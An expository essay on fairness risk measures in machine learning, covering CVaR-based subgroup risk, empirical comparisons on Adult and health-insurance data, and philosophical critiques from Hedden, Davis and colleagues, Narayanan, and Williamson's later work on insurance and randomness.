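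Their preferred score is the mean plus κ times the average amount by which risks exceed the mean, with κ no greater than 1. Groups that do better than average add nothing to the penalty, and the cap on κ keeps the score monotonic, so making a group worse off never improves it. In the four-group example, A's average excess is 0.05 and B's is 0.01, so B has the lower score once κ is above 0.625. Unlike CVaR at a high α, this score always gives some weight to every group.

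Dentcheva and Tian also compare groups within each true class before combining the classes. The bank, for example, would compare groups among people who would repay, and separately among people who would default. This brings the method closer to equality of opportunity, which the 2019 objective does not target.

Dentcheva and Tian ran 100 trials on the Adult data. They measured the share of positive cases correctly identified in each group and divided the lowest share by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means equality. With three racial groups, their method raised the ratio from 0.743 for an ordinary support vector machine to 0.876, significantly better than the other fairness methods. With sex as the sensitive feature, it reached 0.953, but an older method that limits the correlation between predictions and sex did about as well, at 0.948. When they deliberately recorded the wrong sex for 20%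 of the training examples, their method's ratio fell only to 0.946. Their method also had the best F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases, in all of these tests.

Dentcheva and Tian's results were more mixed when they trained on Californian public health insurance data and tested in eight states. With five racial groups, the average ratio rose from 0.747 to 0.819, and their method was the fairest in every state. It had the best F1 score in five states but the worst in Texas, Florida and Georgia, where coverage patterns differ most from the rest. In Texas it scored 0.639, against 0.675 for the ordinary method. They did not include Williamson and Menon's CVaR method in these comparisons, so it is unclear which of the two measures works better.

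Other researchers have asked how far a CVaR measured on a sample can be trusted. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) gives limits on the CVaR of losses within each group, and *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) extends these guarantees to differences between groups. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025) proved limits for CVaR across subgroups, using PAC-Bayesian theory, which John Shawe-Taylor and Williamson helped to start in 1997. Their allowance for sampling error grows when groups are small and when the score counts only the very worst of them. Narrowing the score from the worst half to the worst twentieth makes the allowance about three times as large, other things being equal.

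This is a practical problem for the Rawlsian end of the scale, because the worst-off group may also be small, and the bank can then estimate its risk only roughly. Atbir and colleagues also found that users cannot rely on the guarantee to choose the level. The guarantee is always tightest for the plain average, and in their tests on four datasets with rare classes, the level with the tightest guarantee did not give the best F-score. Atbir and colleagues, like Dentcheva and Tian, use α for the share that CVaR keeps, so an α of 0.9 in Williamson and Menon's notation is 0.1 in theirs.

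CVaR is also used to check classifiers after training. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies it to the fairness gaps of many groups, which is more lenient than looking only at the largest gap. The paper also applies it to quantities other than the loss. *MESD* (2026) uses CVaR to compare how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are across intersecting groups, so that a good average cannot hide one group with very unstable explanations.

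Like the 2018 paper, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) addresses what the best decision rule looks like. It gives optimal rules for a wider range of fairness principles, including Rawls's, and for any level of enforcement, from ignoring fairness to enforcing it fully.

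## Can the mathematics decide which values to build in?

Anyone who wants to minimise a fairness risk measure must first decide what counts as a loss, who belongs to which group, how much weight each group gets, and how much extra attention goes to the groups that do worst. Each of these choices can change which classifier comes out best, and no theorem determines them. Williamson and Menon defend their seven axioms as sensible, but "do not claim that these are the only legitimate measures".

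### The choices inside the formula

In the earlier table, group B has a higher risk than group A (0.090 against 0.048) because the bank sets the loss at 0.8 for a bad loan and 0.2 for a wrongful refusal. An applicant might well swap the two numbers. The bank's 200 decisions would stay the same, but group A's risk would become 0.072 and group B's 0.060, so a follower of Rawls would now help group A first. If a wrongful refusal counted exactly twice as much as a bad loan, the same decisions would give both groups equal risk, and the bank would be perfectly fair by the 2019 definition.

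The bank also correctly refuses 40 people in group B and 16 in group A. These refusals add nothing to the bank's loss, which counts only mistakes. Someone who thinks credit should help poor families build wealth would want a different loss.

The choice of groups matters just as much. Suppose the bank also records sex, and finds an average loss of 0.04 for women in group A, 0.10 for men in group A, 0.10 for women in group B and 0.04 for men in group B. If these four sets are equally large, women and men both average 0.07, and so do groups A and B, so the bank is perfectly fair by sex and by group separately, but not by the two combined.

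Williamson and Menon can deal with this by treating every combination of features as its own group. They suggest, for example, multiplying the weights of the features. If women have a weight of 0.5 and a minority has a weight of 0.1, women in that minority get 0.05, even if they make up only 1% of the applicants.

Users can also set the weights to favour some people over others. Williamson and Menon mention giving a weight of 0.9 to the group the user considers more important to treat well, and 0.1 to the other. Because of law invariance, favouritism can enter only through the weights.

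Giving a group more weight may not have the effect the user intended. Suppose the bank may not use group membership, so it must treat everyone with the same record alike. Among people with one such record, 90% of group A and 60% of group B repay. By the bank's own losses, lending costs an average of 0.08 in group A and 0.32 in group B, while refusing costs 0.18 and 0.12. If group A has the weight of 0.9, the bank lends to everyone with this record. If group B has it, the bank refuses them all, including the 60% of group B who would have repaid. The loss measures the bank's costs, so extra weight on group B only makes the bank more careful about its costs there.

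Someone still has to choose α, the level of CVaR. In the four-group example, the choice between the two classifiers depended on whether α was above about 0.21. Williamson and Menon call α a "tuning parameter", a term engineers use for a setting they adjust until the results look good. But engineers can't determine from test results whether a gain for the worst-off group is worth a loss for the other three.

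Sometimes α and the weights make no difference. If one classifier gives every group its lowest possible risk, it ranks first, or ties for first, under every monotonic measure. A bank with perfect knowledge could find such a classifier if it could use group membership and any rule, because it could then make the best decision for each kind of applicant in each group separately. Trade-offs between groups arise only when a constraint links their decisions, such as a ban on using group membership or a model too simple to fit every group.

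### Who should set them?

At HMI's launch, Lazar said that people must understand their own values and then "represent them in a way that a computer can act upon", according to ANU. A fairness risk measure is a good tool for representing values, but HMI also wanted the values themselves to have democratic backing. By that standard, a data scientist who picks α = 0.9 on their own may have no right to impose the resulting rule, even if it is just.

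Writing the choices down helps. A legislature could publish the loss, the groups, the weights and the level α, and an applicant could read them and object. But people can read a number without understanding its effect. With two equally weighted groups, every α from 0.5 upwards sets the same target, so legislators could debate 0.6 against 0.9 without realising that the choice makes no difference. They would probably do better to compare how the candidate classifiers affect each group, and vote on that.

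A vote would not settle everything either, because a majority could give its own group a weight of 0.9 without violating the axioms. HMI distinguishes just power from legitimate power, and such a rule might have the consent of most of the governed and still be unjust.

In its call for PhD students, ANU listed a related open question about autonomous systems: whether to "approximate moral truth" or "give due weight to disagreement and uncertainty". Someone sure that Rawls was right should set α close to 1, while someone who wants to respect disagreement might set it halfway between Rawls and Harsanyi, at a value neither side thinks is right.

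### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden and the sociologist Jenny Davis, both then at ANU, each raised an objection to fairness mathematics. HMI had chief investigators from both fields, but it is unclear whether either scholar belonged to the project. Hedden's biography for Girona Evidence Week, an academic event, mentions his ANU post but not HMI.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) starts from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the program's predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers added that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly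 the same rate of reoffending in each group.

Several mathematicians then proved that no predictor can satisfy certain combinations of these criteria unless it is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Many people concluded that some unfairness is inevitable. Hedden concludes instead that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness.

His argument is a thought experiment. Each person gets a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. A forecaster reports the number on each person's label as the chance of heads, and predicts heads if it is above one half. Nobody could do better, and the forecaster ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how the forecasts could be unfair to the people in either one.

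In Hedden's example, room A has twelve people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, half the people in each room get heads. The forecaster is wrong about four of the 20 people in room A and eight of the 20 in room B. Among those who get heads, the forecaster wrongly predicts tails for one in ten in room A and four in ten in room B, which violates equality of opportunity. The forecaster also predicts heads for twelve people in room A and ten in room B, which violates demographic parity. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, calibration is the only one the forecaster does not violate.

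One of the ten criteria that fail is equal overall error rates, which is Williamson and Menon's definition of perfect fairness when every mistake counts the same. Hedden does not mention their paper. He notes that someone could write a similar criterion for probability scores, based on their distance from the truth, but knows of nobody who has defended one. Williamson and Menon's 2019 definition gives such a criterion if the loss is the squared error. The coins violate it too, with an average squared error of 0.156 in room A and 0.24 in room B.

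The example less clearly damages the method Williamson and Menon built on their definition. In a simpler case, two rooms are the same size, and coins land as predicted 90% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. The perfect forecaster has subgroup risks of 0.1 and 0.4, which are unequal under the definition. But no other forecaster can get below 0.1 in the first room or 0.4 in the second, so none can get a better score under any monotonic measure.

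Monotonicity is essential here. A saboteur who deliberately gives the wrong prediction for three eighths of the people in the first room is wrong 40% of the time in both rooms, and is therefore perfectly fair by the 2019 definition. If the score is the mean plus twice the standard deviation, which is not monotonic, the saboteur gets a better (lower) score than the perfect forecaster, 0.40 against 0.55. CVaR at α = 0.25 ranks the perfect forecaster first, with 0.30 against 0.40. At α = 0.5 or above, a strongly Rawlsian setting, CVaR depends only on the second room, so it gives both a score of 0.40, even though Hedden calls his forecaster "uniquely optimal".

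The coin example refutes the definition but leaves most of the method intact. It also changes the reason for using the method. Williamson and Menon justify aversity, the axiom that penalises unequal risks, as a penalty for departing from perfect fairness. If unequal risks can be perfectly fair, users need another reason to penalise them, and concern for the worst-off is an obvious candidate.

Hedden would probably accept some uses of this kind. His claim is about predictions, and he thinks the best remedy for an unjust outcome is often to change something other than the algorithm. He gives the example of a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city can keep the charge simple and cut income tax for low earners. Where such remedies are politically impossible, he says, there can be good reason to modify an algorithm that is itself fair. The modification is then a policy, and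 HMI's question about who has the authority to choose it applies.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. A coin's label describes only that coin, but a bank predicts what an applicant will do from what similar people did. The four argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints, so the bank may have to satisfy a criterion that the coin forecaster does not.

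Hedden partly answers this, because his argument also works if people with real credit histories are assigned to the two rooms at random. But a randomly assigned room has no history of oppression and does not affect whether anyone repays a loan. Hedden admits that race and gender differ in both respects. His example shows that unequal error rates need not be unfair, but it gives little guidance on whether they are unfair at a particular bank.

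*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not ordinarily think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different. If that is right, calibration, the one criterion Hedden keeps, is not a requirement of fairness either. The argument would also allow correcting an algorithm's results afterwards to counteract unequal false positive rates, which Hedden's defence of calibration might seem to rule out.

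### Redress instead of fairness

Davis, Williams and Yang (2022) object to the goal of fairness itself in *Algorithmic reparation*. They argue that mathematical corrections "invariably fall short" because they rest on what they call algorithmic idealism. According to a conference version, *Algorithmic Reparation*, idealists assume that society already rewards merit, so they try to remove human prejudice and statistical error and then treat everyone alike. This approach preserves existing inequality.

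One of their examples is a system that Amazon began building in 2014 to rank job applicants. Amazon left out traits such as gender, but the system learned from ten years of the company's own hiring, which had favoured men, and it lowered the scores of applicants who had attended women's colleges or belonged to women's organisations. Amazon tried to fix it, but the system kept relying on other signs of gender, and the company eventually gave up.

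Davis and colleagues would have put gender back in and used it to raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. They would also have adjusted for race, age and disability. If that proved impossible, they would keep machine learning out of hiring. For criminal justice, they suggest that courts require a higher risk score before treating a Black defendant as dangerous, to allow for the heavier policing of poor Black neighbourhoods.

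A fairness risk measure could accommodate part of this, because it doesn't forbid using group membership and its weights can favour a group. But Williamson and Menon's loss depends only on the true answer and the decision, so it treats a mistake as equally bad whoever suffers it. Davis and colleagues point out that a prison sentence does additional damage to Black defendants, their families and their communities. A designer could write a separate loss for each group, but somebody would then have to decide how much the losses should differ.

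Accuracy is also not the same as redress. The bank that gave group B a weight of 0.9 refused its members loans. A bank seeking redress would lend to more of them, including some who are bad risks according to the records. The designer would have to build that aim into the loss, because no choice of weights or α can supply it.

Davis and colleagues also propose that archivists help choose and document the training data, and that the communities a system affects help design it. They expect resistance from people who believe society is already fair, and legal trouble where the law forbids decision-makers from using protected traits.

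Under HMI's standard, that resistance is a problem of legitimacy as well as a practical obstacle. If most voters reject redress, a public agency that builds it in anyway may be acting justly, but it is not responding to the will of the governed. Consulting the affected communities gives the agency some legitimacy, but those communities are only part of the electorate.

*Redress and worldmaking* (Zhang, 2023), a largely sympathetic response, calls the reparative approach a "compelling alternative" to fairness frameworks. It also points out that philosophers disagree about what reparations are, and distinguishes different approaches to them in housing. This matters for anyone writing the software, because an instruction to repair injustice is no more precise than an instruction to be fair.

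In his paper, Hedden instead lists reparations among the changes a society could make outside the algorithm, and warns against giving the algorithm too much of the responsibility. Davis and colleagues also want wider social and legal reforms, but they would change the algorithm too. They think automation leaves no neutral option, because machine learning systems tend to entrench and intensify the inequalities they produce. Davis and Williams (2026) have since expanded this argument into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*.

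Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is sceptical of the whole debate for another reason. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so its harms can be understood only in the context of the organisation and politics around it. For instance, the bank's subgroup risks do not show whether the people it turned away found credit elsewhere.

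### Williamson's later work

At Tübingen, Williamson took up some of the questions that his earlier papers had left to the user. In 2024 he and Christian Fröhlich published a comparison of machine learning and insurance, where people have argued about fair classification for much longer. They used the comparison to question calibration as a standard of fairness.

For example, one insurer might put all young drivers in a single class with a 10% chance of an accident, while another splits them by type of car into two equal-sized classes with chances of 5% and 15%. Both insurers can be perfectly calibrated, yet a driver in the 15% class may pay three times as much as a friend in the 5% class at the second insurer, and the same as that friend at the first.

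Fröhlich and Williamson also drew attention to responsibility, which the 2019 formula leaves out. A group's subgroup risk is the same whether its members chose the behaviour behind it or had it forced on them. Their comparison doesn't overturn the earlier mathematics, but it does bear on whether and how insurers should personalise their prices, a question ANU had set for HMI.

*Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) examines the choice of groups further. Many fairness criteria, including demographic parity, require one thing to be statistically independent of another. Researchers usually treat independence as clear and basic, but Derr and Williamson go back to the theory of probability that Richard von Mises began to publish in 1919, in which probabilities are long-run frequencies in a sequence of data.

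For von Mises, a sequence is random if the frequencies stay the same in any part of it picked out by a rule that does not look at the outcomes being picked. If a coin alternates between heads and tails forever, picking every third toss still gives heads half the time, but picking every second toss gives only heads or only tails. Whether the sequence counts as random therefore depends on which rules are allowed.

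Group membership works in the same way. The bank lends to 131 of its 200 applicants, or 65.5%. Selecting only group A raises the rate to 76%, and selecting only group B lowers it to 55%, so the decisions are not random relative to these groups. Demographic parity would require the rate to stay the same for each group. Choosing the groups to which a bank must be fair therefore means choosing the rules relative to which its decisions must be random. Derr and Williamson conclude that the two choices are equally open to dispute and neither has a universally right answer.

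Adding more groups does not solve this problem. Parity for women and parity for group B do not guarantee parity for women in group B, so a critic can always ask for a finer division. The bank also cannot satisfy everyone by including every conceivable group, because one such group is exactly the people who got loans. Von Mises' theory excludes a rule that selects on the outcome, but a combination of address, age and job may pick out nearly the same people, and somebody has to decide whether that combination counts as a group.

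This revises the starting point of Williamson's earlier papers more than their results. In 2018 and 2019, he and Menon began with a sensitive feature that somebody had already chosen, and their theorems still hold for any feature a user chooses. Derr and Williamson explain why a theorem cannot determine that choice.
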